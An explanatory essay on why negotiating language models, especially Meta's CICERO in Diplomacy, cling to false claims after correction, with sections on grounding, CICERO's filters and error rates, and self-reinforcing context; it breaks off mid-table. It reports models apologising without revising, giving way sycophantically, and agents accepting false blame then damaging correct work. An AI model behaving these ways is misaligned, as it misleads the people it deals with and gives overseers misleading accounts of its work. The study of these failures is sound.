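# Why language-model negotiators cling to false claims after being corrected

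## What it means for a negotiating model to derail and not notice

A language model negotiating with a person or another model sometimes asserts something false or proposes something impossible, then keeps arguing from it after the other party points out the error. Sondej (2023), in *Escalation and stubbornness caused by hallucination*, called this "stubborn derailment" after reading dialogues of CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, and described the program as oblivious to its own derailment.

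Suppose a wholesaler has a model sell 40 surplus chairs at 30 euros each and puts the stock list in its instructions. A buyer asks how many chairs there are, and the model answers 60 and offers them all for 1,800 euros. The buyer has the same stock list, so she pastes it into the chat and points to the line that reads 40. The model apologises for the confusion, thanks her for checking, and offers the 60 chairs for 1,700 euros if she collects them by Friday. She repeats that there are only 40. The model replies that it understands her concern about the quantity, and that 1,700 euros is still a fair price for 60 chairs.

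### How the model writes each message

A language model reads a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how software uses these probabilities to hold a conversation. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the message is complete. The text the model reads at each step is its *context*. In a dialogue, the context starts with instructions that set out the model's role, and it grows with every message from the model or the other party.

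By the time the chair seller writes its third message, its context contains the stock list, its first offer of 60 chairs, the buyer's correction, its apology and its second offer of 60. The correction added a few lines to this text but removed nothing. Unless the developers have built a separate record of the stock outside the model, there is nowhere to replace 60 with 40. The model has to work out the right number from a text that contains both, with the wrong one in its own earlier messages.

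The figure of 60 is a *hallucination*, a statement by a model that is false or has no basis in the facts available to it. Here it is both. If a model with no stock list wrote "40 chairs", the number would be correct but still a hallucination, because the model had no basis for it. The term describes only the statement itself, not how the model responds when someone objects.

### Grounding and repair

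People also constantly say wrong things to each other, and conversation has routines for dealing with this. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) used *grounding* to mean the joint work speakers do to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. On their account, a contribution has two phases, in which one person presents an utterance and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. Before that point, the listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without catching the words, or may have caught the words without understanding what the speaker meant. When the evidence suggests a problem, the speakers turn to *repair*, an exchange in which they find and fix it.

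People take special care with numbers in conversation. In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan quote, a speaker gives an address as forty-nine Skipton Place and the listener repeats "forty-one". The speaker answers "nine", twice, and the listener says "forty-nine, Skipton Place" and moves on to the next part of the address. The repair takes seconds, and the listener completes it by using the right number. Speakers have good reason to correct errors quickly, since an uncorrected error tends to produce more.

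The chair seller's reply gives the buyer conflicting evidence about whether the correction worked. The seller apologizes, which people ordinarily take as a sign that they have been understood, but then quotes a price for 60 chairs, which suggests that the correction failed. A buyer who notices only the apology will think the correction worked.

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had models bargain over shared resources. They distinguish static grounding, which links words to a fixed set of facts, from dynamic grounding, which the parties build up turn by turn. The chair seller fails at both. Its first message does not match the stock list, and its later messages do not reflect what the buyer has established since.

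However, grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense requires only understanding. A person can understand a correction and still reject it, so a false claim disappears from a negotiation only if the negotiator also accepts the correction.

### Noticing, admitting and revising

*Stubborn derailment* is a run of messages that keeps relying on a false claim after the other party has given adequate reason to drop it. The first "60 chairs" is only a mistake, and the derailment begins with the offer that follows the stock list. The list is an adequate reason, whereas a bare "that can't be right" would have challenged the claim without giving one. A message can also rely on a claim without repeating it. If the model had written "you are right, 40 chairs" and then asked for 1,800 euros, the old unit price times 60, it would still have been relying on the false count.

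When a model's false claim is challenged, the model should *notice* the error, *admit* it, and *revise* its later claims and actions. It can fail at any of these while appearing to succeed at the others.

The most misleading failure is the one in the chair sale, where the model acknowledges a correction but does not revise accordingly. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, looked for this failure in writing, planning and coding tasks. A user made an ambiguous request and later clarified it in a short, explicit message, and the researchers checked whether traces of the earlier reading survived in the final output. In their opening example, an assistant assumes that a memo is for a board meeting. When told that it is for engineers examining a failed rollout, the assistant adds root causes but keeps the boardroom tone. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the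 correction in 93.5% of cases and revised their work in 86.4%. In writing tasks, they acknowledged it in 84.0% and revised in 94.3%, so some models must have revised without saying so. These averages over groups of tasks do not show how often an individual reply acknowledged the correction but failed to revise. The experiment also covered only two Gemini models from 2025, one of which acted as judge, and the users were asking for help rather than bargaining.

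An apology alone is an even weaker signal. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who disputed an answer. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those kept the original claim, not much less than the 68.1% of replies without an apology. These figures are not a count of derailments. On the factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were correct and the simulated users offered no evidence against them, so keeping the claim was usually right and the apology was out of place. The figures do show that whether a model apologizes is nearly independent of whether it keeps its claim. People may still take an apology as a sign that the claim has changed. In a study of undergraduates, *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), apologies from the system were the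 strongest positive predictor of students' continued engagement. That is only a correlation, but it fits the worry that a buyer who receives an apology will stop checking the arithmetic.

A model can also correct a claim without acknowledging the error. The chair seller might quote 1,200 euros for 40 chairs in its next message without mentioning its earlier figure of 60. This is enough to settle the price, but it works less well if the buyer has forwarded the earlier offer to a colleague, who then has two quantities and no statement of which one is correct.

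Noticing is harder to isolate because an observer can see only indirect signs of it. Admitting an error and revising the answer are weak signs, since models also do both when their original answer was right. In an example from *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), a second model, playing an angry user, told the small model Qwen3-8B that Alexander Zverev, not Novak Djokovic, had won the 2021 Australian Open. Qwen had correctly named Djokovic, but it replied that it had made a mistake, named Zverev as the winner and supplied a score for a final that never took place.

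The clearest separation of the three steps comes from a study of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely told 14 models that their correct work had caused a fault. They scored separately whether the agent accepted the blame, whether it cited the evidence in favour of its work, and whether it then damaged the work. Grok 4.5 accepted the blame but left everything intact in 6.41% of its runs, which the researchers call verbal capitulation. In 11.52% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence that its work was sound and then damaged the work. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that a website's security certificate had no replacement but deleted the certificate's entry, which took the site off its encrypted connection. The study contains no negotiation, and it does not measure derailment, because these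 agents gave way where the chair seller holds on. Still, it shows that a model can write down the decisive fact and act against it a few steps later, much as a negotiator would if it wrote "40" and priced 60.

### One confident answer and a sequence that will not change

An *ordinary confident error* is a wrong answer that a model states with high confidence. Anyone who knows the stock can identify one from the seller's first message alone. Stubborn derailment requires a sequence of messages that includes an adequate challenge, so a test that asks each question once can detect confident errors but not derailments.

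The two properties can vary independently, which gives four combinations. In the table, confidence means the confidence expressed in the first message, which may differ from the model's measurable confidence.

| First message | After the stock list, the model yields | After the stock list, the model persists |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence: "We have exactly 60 chairs." | It offers 40 chairs for 1,200 euros. An ordinary confident error, repaired at the first attempt. | It offers 60 chairs for 1,700 euros. A confident error that has become a stubborn derailment. |
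| Low confidence: "I think there are about 60, but do check." | It thanks the buyer and offers 40 chairs for 1,200 euros. A tentative mistake, repaired. | It agrees that the count "may need confirming" and still offers 60 chairs for 1,700 euros. A stubborn derailment without a confident error. |

People are likely to overlook the lower right-hand cell because every message in it sounds modest. A reader who screened the conversation for overconfident language would pass it, and the buyer would still have no usable offer. In the upper left-hand cell, by contrast, the model is flatly wrong but drops the claim when it sees the stock list, so the buyer loses one message.

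Yielding is a good sign only under the table's assumption that the model's claim is false and the challenge is sound. It doesn't show that a negotiator can tell a good correction from a bad one. Suppose the buyer wrongly insists that there are 30 chairs and the model agrees. If the model never had a stock list, it may have agreed because it had no information to contradict her. If the list was in its context, the more likely explanation is *sycophancy*, giving way to a user's view regardless of the truth. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) makes this distinction in its test cases for sycophancy. It keeps only facts that a model judges correctly, because agreement with a false claim about an unfamiliar fact can come from not knowing.

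### Bluffing, bargaining hard, anchoring and being right

Negotiators repeat themselves for many reasons, and most of these are not derailment.

A seller who *bluffs* says something false to gain by it, such as that another customer has offered 35 euros a chair. The chair seller's claim of 60 chairs would be a poor bluff, because the buyer already has the list and will count the chairs on delivery. A human seller would also normally drop a bluff once the other side had produced proof. Error is therefore the better explanation, though this doesn't prove it. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a person comes to say something false: believing it in good faith, deceiving on purpose, or making things up without much thought. They argue that only the last applies literally to a dialogue model, though the model can play a character who believes or deceives. *Difficulties with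 Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related problem for testing this. When a prompt sets a model up to deceive, an observer cannot easily tell whether the model is deceiving strategically or playing a deceitful character, and larger and newer models mostly rated one well-known set of such prompts as implausible. A model told to sell hard may make false claims as a pushy salesman in a novel would.

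*Hard bargaining* involves no false claim. "Thirty euros a chair, and I won't go lower" is a demand, which the buyer can refuse or outlast but cannot correct, so the model may repeat it twenty times without derailing. That changes when a demand depends on a false claim, as in "I can't let 60 chairs go for less than 1,700".

*Anchoring* means staying close to an early offer or plan when a better one is available. Yao and colleagues list stubborn anchoring to early proposals as one of four ways in which their pairs of models missed the best joint division of resources. The early proposal can be feasible but worse than the alternative, as when the seller keeps offering 40 chairs alone to a buyer who would pay well for chairs and tables together. In a transcript, anchoring looks like clinging to a false claim, because the negotiator keeps repeating an early number in both cases. A reader can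 tell them apart by checking whether the number is wrong or just unprofitable.

The remaining case is *justified firmness*. If the list shows 40 and the buyer says 30 without evidence, the model should stay at 40 but remain open to evidence it has not seen. Mao and colleagues designed their tasks so that the agent could not confirm or refute the accusation with a local check, and they treat keeping the work and asking for the missing evidence as the correct response. A seller could do the same by holding to 40 and asking where the 30 comes from. If the buyer then pastes a stock list with a later date, the seller should reconsider.

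Derailment is harder to distinguish from justified refusal in a negotiation than in a quiz or a coding task, because the person offering the correction usually stands to gain from it. A buyer has reasons to dispute a quantity, a defect or a delivery date whether or not she is right. So a model's refusal to accept a correction is not enough to show that it has derailed. The observer also needs to know what was true and whether the model had adequate reason to accept it by then.

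### What "stubborn" and "oblivious" describe

"Stubborn" and "oblivious" usually describe people, but here they describe a model's behaviour. "Stubborn" means that the model keeps repeating the false claim in its messages, and "oblivious" means that nothing in its messages or later actions shows that it has registered the correction. We can't infer from either behaviour what the model represents internally. The buyer would receive the same reply whether the model retained some internal trace of the number 40 that had too little influence on its next offer, or processed the buyer's line as a complaint about price and carried nothing from it about quantity.

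Shanahan and colleagues give another reason for caution, using the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it. A dialogue model that has supposedly picked one will sometimes name a different object if the user regenerates its final answer, though each object fits the answers so far. The model never settled on one object. It may not have settled on the 60 chairs either. If the wholesaler regenerated the model's second offer ten times and eight of the offers were for 40 chairs, the seller would have seemed stubborn only because the buyer happened to receive one of the other two.

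## The CICERO case: the transcripts and the system behind them

Sondej found his examples of stubborn derailment in dialogues where a person negotiated moves in a board game with CICERO, a program Meta presented in November 2022. These dialogues are easier to examine than most negotiations because anyone can check whether the rules allow a proposed move. Meta also published a detailed account of how the program wrote its messages.

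### Diplomacy and the bounce

In Diplomacy, seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for territory on a map divided into provinces. Their pieces, armies and fleets, are all equally strong, and a province holds only one at a time. Before each turn the players talk privately and may promise anything, but their promises are not binding. They then write orders for their pieces and reveal them at the same time. A piece can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or *support* another piece, including another player's, which adds its strength to that piece. An attacker needs support to drive out a defender, so players depend on each other's help and spend much of their time arranging it.

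When two equally strong pieces try to enter the same province, both stay where they were. The rules call this a standoff, and players usually call it a *bounce*. Two players may arrange a bounce when each would rather leave a province empty than let the other take it.

In a caption to his dialogues, Sondej writes that a bounce needs an empty area and that bouncing in "Sev" (Sevastopol, where Russia has a fleet at the start of the game) was therefore impossible. This is wrong as a general statement of the rules. Under both Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) and Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the edition current when CICERO played, two equal forces can bounce over an occupied province, and the piece already there stays. Both use the example of a German army in Berlin and a Russian army in Warsaw that are ordered to enter Silesia. Neither army gets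 in, whether Silesia is empty or a third piece is holding there. The piece in Sevastopol could also have had orders to leave, and since all orders take effect together, two other pieces could then have bounced over the vacated province.

Sondej may have meant something narrower. A bounce over a piece that stays put keeps nothing empty, so CICERO's proposal could have been pointless but legal. It could also have been impossible for another reason, for example because one of the two players had no piece next to Sevastopol. We can't tell from the caption, which gives no positions. This matters for whether this was a derailment at all, because CICERO would have had an adequate reason to drop the proposal if told "My fleet is staying in Sevastopol, so a bounce there gains us nothing", but not if told only that Sevastopol was occupied.

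### What Sondej reported

Sondej wrote his two-page paper for Apart Research's October 2023 hackathon on multi-agent safety. In his account, the language model inside CICERO normally argues for plans made by other parts of the program, but it can depart from them and start arguing for something nonsensical, and the negotiation then gets stuck. He considered the harm in these games "relatively benign", but worried that a real-world negotiator that occasionally proposed something reckless might fixate on that proposal in the same way.

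The evidence is a set of dialogues that Sondej picked to illustrate the problem. He does not report how many dialogues he read, how many contained a hallucination, how often the human player objected, or how often CICERO then dropped the claim. The last figure would be the most useful, because even if CICERO gave way after nine objections out of ten, someone searching for stubborn cases would still find the tenth, and readers would see only that one. Sondej mentions that he had analysed CICERO's public dialogues before, but he gives no figures from that analysis in the paper.

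He also concedes that hallucination was "quite rare" in CICERO. He credits the message filters that Meta's researchers placed between the language model and the other players, and adds that other developers may not put in the work such filters require. The paper is best read as a case report, which gives some reason to think that a negotiator can get stuck on a false claim while a person objects, but no basis for estimating how often this happens. Sondej blames high, unjustified confidence, but he did not measure it. He had not tested his suggested remedies, such as human supervisors who can step into a negotiation.

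### Venice and Tunis

Meta published an exchange that comes close to Sondej's description. It appears as an example of inconsistent dialogue in the research team's *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) and in *CICERO* (2022), Meta's public announcement of the program. CICERO was playing Austria, and one of the researchers was playing Italy. CICERO asked whether Italy could move one army from Venice to Piedmont and another from Apulia into Venice, and Italy said this was the plan. Later CICERO wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there. Italy replied, "You suggested I move to Venice!" and then offered support for a move to the Aegean and confirmed that Venice would hold. CICERO answered that all was good in that case and accepted the support.

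CICERO's reply addresses Italy's offer and the promise to hold but not the correction, and nothing in it suggests that CICERO had registered the complaint. Still, this was not a stubborn derailment, because CICERO's preference that Italy stay out of Venice was not a false claim about the board. Italy also agreed to it at once, so CICERO had no occasion to persist. It is unknown what CICERO would have written if Italy had demanded an explanation.

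In an exchange over Tunis, by contrast, CICERO was right not to give way. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) present the exchange as a success in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Playing France, CICERO told Turkey, again one of the researchers, that it needed Tunis for now. Turkey refused and demanded the province for itself. CICERO repeated that it needed Tunis and pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome. Turkey called these targets impossible. CICERO replied that Turkey could move from Greece to the Ionian Sea and from the Ionian to the Tyrrhenian Sea, then take Rome in the autumn turn. Turkey conceded that CICERO was right.

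The demand for Tunis was hard bargaining and made no factual claim to correct. But CICERO also made a factual claim about whether Turkey could take Rome, and held to it after the other player had flatly denied it. It also gave a sequence of moves that Turkey could check against the board. A monitor that counted refusals to yield would have flagged the exchange over Tunis but not the one over Venice, which ends in agreement.

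The researchers chose both exchanges, so neither shows how often such exchanges occur. Meta's project page has further dialogues, all showing successful bargaining. In one, CICERO, playing Germany, asks France for Munich and Holland. It accepts France's terms, letting France have Liverpool and agreeing not to attack London, so the program could make concessions. Meta had reason to select smooth negotiations, though, just as Sondej had reason to select breakdowns.

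### How a plan became a message

CICERO dates from 2022, and its error rates apply only to that system. Its language model was small by current standards, wrote only about Diplomacy, and imitated human players, whereas current assistants follow instructions. General-purpose models now play the game without special training. CICERO's design is still worth following step by step because it shows several places where a correction could get lost.

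A separate planner chose what to negotiate for, and the language model put the plan into words. According to Meta, the program predicted what every player would do, refined the prediction by planning, wrote several candidate messages and filtered them. The planner gave the language model an *intent*, a set of moves for CICERO and for the player it was writing to. CICERO's moves were the ones it currently planned to make. For the other player, the planner picked the moves that were best for CICERO among those the player seemed likely to make.

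CICERO recomputed its intent every time it sent or received a message, except that in the fast games of its online league it saved time by reusing an intent for several outgoing messages until a new message came in. An objection from the player it was writing to would therefore have made it plan again. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England, played by CICERO, proposes a bounce in the English Channel, and France declines because it needs to move elsewhere to protect itself against Italy. The planner then produces a new intent in which England goes to the North Sea, and the language model writes that England will move there instead.

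How far another player's words could shift the plan depended on a formula. The planner assumed that each player wants a good result but also tends to do what people usually do after such a conversation. For player *i*, it looked for the policy π_i, a probability for each possible set of orders, that maximises

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected score when the others follow the policies π_−i. The policy τ_i is what a model trained on human games predicts from the board and the dialogue. D_KL measures how far π_i departs from that prediction, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing.

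CICERO chose its own orders *a* by a similar rule, maximising u_i(a) + λ log τ_i(a), with λ at 0.003. If the conversation makes one set of orders ten times less likely than another, the less likely set loses 0.003 × 2.3 with natural logarithms, or about 0.007, on a scale where the average player scores 0.143. A modest advantage on the board was therefore enough to outweigh the effect of the conversation.

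The researchers had good reason to give the conversation so little weight. In one test, Russia thanked England for agreeing to convoy an army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. Before the message, the model that imitated human players predicted an English convoy to Norway with a probability of about 94%. Afterwards, it predicted a convoy to Belgium with a probability of 85%. The planner removed this weakness, according to the *Supplementary Materials*. It could still respond to what people wrote. In a demonstration, CICERO pulled back its fleet and began to move its armies away from the coast when England accepted a peace offer, but attacked when England answered with hostility.

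One can infer from this design that an objection could not directly change the plan. If a player wrote that a proposed move was impossible, the planner only adjusted its predictions of what people do after exchanging such messages, without assessing whether the statement was true.

The language model took as input the intent, the board, the recent orders and CICERO's conversations with all the other players. This input could hold at most 2,048 tokens, so in a long game it left out some of the older messages. The model had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the researchers had trained it on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games.

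Two expert players rated CICERO's unfiltered messages in 126 game situations. A version given only the conversation wrote messages consistent with the board in 61.9% of situations. Adding the board raised this to 84.1%, and adding the intent raised it to 87.3%. The full model therefore still contradicted the board in about one situation in eight. The experts had co-written the paper and had picked situations they found interesting, so the rate in ordinary play may have been different.

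Intents consisted of moves, which Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge gave CICERO little control over asking questions or explaining its actions. This limitation matters more for corrections than for first proposals, because the planner could replace one proposal with another but could not instruct the language model to admit a mistake or say why the plan had changed. The Venice exchange is what one would expect from such a system, though nobody has published the intents behind it. The researchers also warned that people might respond to a bad message by asking the agent to explain its error, a difficult task that could lead to further mistakes.

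### What the filters caught

Sixteen classifiers checked every draft for nonsense. The researchers had trained them to distinguish human players' messages from corrupted ones, which might name the wrong place or not follow from the conversation. Some training examples targeted weaknesses of the language model, such as miscounting pieces by one or two. A draft failed if any classifier rated it above a set threshold. On 362 messages labelled by experts, the classifiers together caught 83% of the nonsense. In the league, they blocked about 53% of all drafts.

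One of the sixteen classifiers looked for bad justifications, because the language model was poor at explaining complex sets of moves. It flagged 18.8% of drafts in live games, the second-highest rate of any classifier. Explanations may have been especially likely to be blocked, although the published figures do not show how many of the flagged drafts were explanations.

Another filter checked whether a draft fitted its intent, and blocked the draft if it made CICERO's planned moves look less likely. On a test set of 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of those that contradicted their intent and blocked 24% of the others. The 65% is a rough figure because the set contained only 20 contradictions. A further filter removed drafts that would have hurt CICERO's prospects, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim.

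The check that bears most directly on stubbornness blocked drafts that repeated, word for word, a message CICERO had already sent in the same turn. It caught 51 of 1,330 sampled raw drafts (3.8%), so the language model repeated itself fairly often. The check would have allowed a reworded repeat, such as "so we bounce in Silesia, right?" after "let's bounce in Silesia", or an exact repeat sent a turn later.

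### How much nonsense remained

To set the thresholds of the sixteen classifiers, the researchers used 1,448 messages from games during development, of which experts had labelled 348 as nonsense. At the chosen thresholds, the classifiers flagged 63.19% of all messages and caught 90.2% of the nonsense. That left 533 messages unflagged, 34 of them nonsense, which suggests that roughly 6% of the messages that reached other players were nonsense.

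| | Nonsense | Sensible | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 314 | 601 | 915 |
| Passed | 34 | 499 | 533 |
| Total | 348 | 1,100 | 1,448 |

Of the 533 messages that passed, 34 (about 6%) were nonsense. CICERO sent an average of 128 messages per game, so at this rate about 8 of them would have been nonsense. The table also shows that the classifiers blocked more than half of the sensible messages, and that the language model had to write an average of 2.72 drafts to get one through. Stricter thresholds would have caught more errors but also blocked more sensible messages.

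This estimate assumes that drafts in the league contained the same share of nonsense as the development messages, and that the classifiers caught the same share of it. The second assumption is generous, because the researchers had chosen the thresholds to do well on the development messages. But the estimate ignores the other filters, which would have removed some of the remaining nonsense. In a later set of 1,457 messages, only 214 were nonsensical, about 15% compared with 24% in the development set. Combining that 15% with the 83% catch rate and the 53% of drafts blocked in live play gives about 5%, or 7 messages per game.

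Most of these messages would not have started a derailment. The experts marked any message that did not make sense, including irrelevant replies. Even a false claim led to a derailment only if CICERO stuck to it after a sound objection. Several nonsensical messages per game are therefore consistent with Sondej's impression that the cases he describes were rare.

### How one false claim could get through repeatedly

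If 6% of messages had been nonsensical at random, three in a row would have turned up about once in 4,000 messages, or once or twice in the 5,277 that CICERO sent in the whole league. Those three messages would seldom have been about the same thing, so a conversation that stays stuck on one false claim needs a cause that links the errors. Neither Sondej nor Meta's researchers traced a stuck dialogue to its cause, so the following account is inference from CICERO's design.

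The trouble probably began in the language model. The researchers gave it only intents made up of legal moves, so a proposal that broke the rules would mean that the model had strayed from its intent. Once CICERO had sent the proposal, it was part of the model's context, and Bakhtin and colleagues warned that an incoherent message made further ones more likely. The human player's objection would have produced a new intent, again with legal moves, but the model could stray from that one too.

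The filters would then have checked nearly the same proposal on the same board. Classifiers that had missed the error once would probably have missed it again in a rewording, and the check for repeats blocked only exact copies. An honest reply to the objection would have been harder to produce and get through the filters, because it needed an explanation, which the intent could not supply and which one classifier screened especially strictly. The filters may therefore have made CICERO's messages more sensible on average while still favouring restating a proposal over explaining why it was wrong.

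Researchers could test this account because Meta released CICERO's code. They would need a stuck dialogue and the intent behind each message. If the disputed move was no longer in the intents but CICERO kept proposing it in messages, the error came from the language model. If the move was in the intents throughout, CICERO was arguing for a legal plan and the human player may have been mistaken, which is worth checking given the doubt over Sevastopol.

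### CICERO's record against people

Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who had not been told they were facing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it occasionally sent messages that did not fit the board or contradicted its own plans, but no in-game message showed that a player had recognised it as a program. They suspect that time pressure helped hide the errors, since players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and that people make similar mistakes. Five minutes also left players little time to pursue a correction.

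A good score does not show that the conversations made sense. In simulated games against six copies of a program that imitated human players, CICERO scored 32.0% with its nonsense filters and 35.8% without them. The researchers attribute the higher score to the fact that CICERO could send more messages without the filters, and the imitation programs responded more to the number of friendly messages than to their content.

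*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much CICERO's messages helped it win. Copies of CICERO played 180 games against each other, with limits on what kind of messages some of them could send. The best form of communication gained a copy 0.2 more supply centres, the provinces that count towards victory, than random messages from old games did, a difference within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. If talking mattered so little to the result, a stuck conversation would seldom have made CICERO lose a game, which fits Sondej's view that the effect was benign.

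The same researchers also ran 24 games with people, two to four in each, and filled the other seats with copies of CICERO. The people knew they would be playing against a program. CICERO won 20 of the games. Before each turn's negotiation, the researchers recorded which moves each player was planning. They counted a suggestion as successful if the player who received it had not planned the suggested move but then made it. People's suggestions succeeded 21.1% of the time with other people and 8.6% of the time with CICERO.

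By this measure, CICERO was less than half as open to human suggestions as people were. This comes closest to measuring its stubbornness, but it concerns advice about moves, not corrections of false claims. CICERO was usually the stronger player, so rejecting a suggestion may often have been the better choice. It was also less persuasive than the people, and 10.9% of its suggestions to them succeeded.

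Players marked 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO as lies, but 7.1% of those from other people. Yet an automatic count found broken commitments in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people and in 1.5% of the messages between people. The count is unreliable, since only about half of the cases it flagged were real. Still, the two results suggest that players distrusted CICERO for reasons other than broken promises. They may have been reacting to its hallucinations and contradictions, because a player who receives a false statement cannot easily tell a mistake from a lie. They may also have been prejudiced against a player they knew was a program. Players got better at identifying CICERO as a game went on, and they told it more lies than they told each other.

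Wongkamjan and colleagues logged 2,632 of CICERO's intents alongside its messages, but they did not count false claims, objections to them or CICERO's replies to the objections. Searching those records for disputed proposals could show whether CICERO kept proposing moves in its messages after its planner had dropped them.

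## Theory: why a false claim can survive a correction

CICERO's planner and filters may help explain why it repeated itself, but most language models that negotiate have neither, so a general explanation has to work for a model that only reads its context and writes the next message. There are three main candidates: the model's earlier messages may act as evidence for its next one, it may have good reason to discount what the other party tells it, or its training may have rewarded it for holding a position.

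### A model's own messages as evidence

In a simple urn model, the chair seller starts with one wrong ball and four right ones. Each time it states the stock, it draws a ball, writes "40" if the ball is right or "60" if it is wrong, and puts the ball back. Every false statement adds another wrong ball. The chance of a false statement therefore rises from 1 in 5 (20%) at the start to 2 in 6 (33%) after one false statement, 3 in 7 (43%) after two and 4 in 8 (50%) after three.

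If the buyer's correction adds one right ball, the chance falls to 4 in 9, or 44%. Bringing it back to 20% would take 12 right balls in all. A correction that repeats the error, such as "there are 40 chairs, not 60", might add one ball of each kind and leave the chance at 50%. Starting a new conversation would remove all the added balls.

The urn only illustrates that a correction can make an error less likely and still leave it more likely than it was at the start. It is not a model of a neural network, which does not give every statement equal weight. A pasted stock list, for example, could count for far more than one ball.

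Probability theorists have long studied a similar process, the Pólya urn, in which every draw adds a ball of the colour drawn and so makes that colour more likely on the next draw. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) connects it to prediction. If an observer does not know how often a stranger makes false statements, the urn's rule can be the correct way to update a forecast of whether the stranger's next statement will be false. But a language model applies what it learned from predicting other people's text to its own text.

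Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed the resulting mistake, which they call self-delusion. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns to predict the expert. It learns that the expert picks each box half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize. Then the model has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and treats the choice as if the expert had made it:

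P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = 1

The model is now certain of a prize after what was really a coin toss. The correct calculation treats the choice as an *intervention*, written "do", which the prize's location did not cause:

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = 1/2

A model selling chairs without a stock list could make the same mistake. Suppose 40 and 60 chairs are equally likely, and people in the training dialogues who stated a count were right 90% of the time because they had looked. The model guesses 60. If it treats this guess like one of those people's statements, its probability for 60 rises from 50% to 90%, although it has learned nothing about the stock.

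The original chair seller had the list, which makes its behaviour harder to explain as self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues show that the delusion disappears once the model can see where the prize is, because its own choice then adds no information. An ideal predictor would take 40 from the list. Self-delusion therefore fits a negotiator that has invented a missing fact better than one that contradicts a document in its context. But the paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that behaves much like the chair seller. A customer tells it twice that the menu has tacos, not cheeseburgers, and it agrees both times but goes back to cheeseburgers at the next question.

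Simple copying could keep a false claim going even with the list in view. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) found that GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, assigned a repeated phrase such as "I don't know" a higher probability with each repetition. They called this a positive feedback loop and observed it for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. Bakhtin and colleagues cited this work when they warned of feedback loops in CICERO's messages.

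In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by repeating sentences up to 100 times in the context of a model with 750 million parameters. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in a sentence. The average probability kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. The urn reproduces the rise but not the levelling off, since an unbroken run of false statements would push its chance of error towards 100%. It also treats all claims alike, whereas in the experiment the probability of a sentence rose faster if it was high to begin with. If that holds in negotiations, the most plausible false claims will be the hardest to correct.

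These experiments on wording show that a model that has begun a sentence from its context will probably finish it in the same way. But a negotiator can repeat a claim without repeating the sentence, as when it turns "60 chairs for 1,700 euros" into "the full lot of 60 at a discount". *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that a single word can also recur in models that listen and talk at the same time. The more often researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up, the more the models used it over the next 20 seconds. But a model can repeat a word without repeating the claim, since the chair seller could write "60" while admitting that 60 was wrong.

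Holtzman and colleagues also found that loops occurred mainly when software searched for the most probable text, and that picking tokens at random from the likelier ones largely avoided them. Chat systems usually pick tokens at random, so word-for-word loops should be rarer in negotiations than in these experiments. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared loops that arose on their own with repetition that researchers induced through examples in the prompt. The probability of repeating rose in both cases, but it started high in the natural loops and low in the induced ones, which suggests that different processes can produce the same text.

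### Reasons to discount an objection

A negotiator that rejects a correction may be reasoning well, because people also object to true claims when they can gain by it. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and knows that about 900 are true, so it is 90% sure of each. In either case below, its partner objects to 90 of the 100 false claims. A careful partner might also object to 5% of the true claims by mistake, which adds 45 objections. Of the 135 objections, 90 are correct, so an objection raises the chance that a claim is false from 10% to 67%. A partner who wants a better price might object to 60% of the true claims, which adds 540 objections. Only 90 of the 630 objections are correct, so an objection raises the chance to just 14%.

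If *q* is the share of true claims that the partner disputes, the general formula is

P(wrong | objection) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × q)

When *q* reaches 0.9, the partner objects to true and false claims equally often, so an objection carries no information about whether a claim is true. Repeating the objection adds no information either if the partner would have repeated it whether or not the claim was true.

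The result also depends on how sure the model was before the objection. If it reached 90% only by treating its own guess as evidence, it should have started at 50%, and the same objection should leave it much less sure of the claim.

| Confidence before the objection | Chance of error if the partner disputes 5% of true claims | Chance of error if the partner disputes 60% of true claims |
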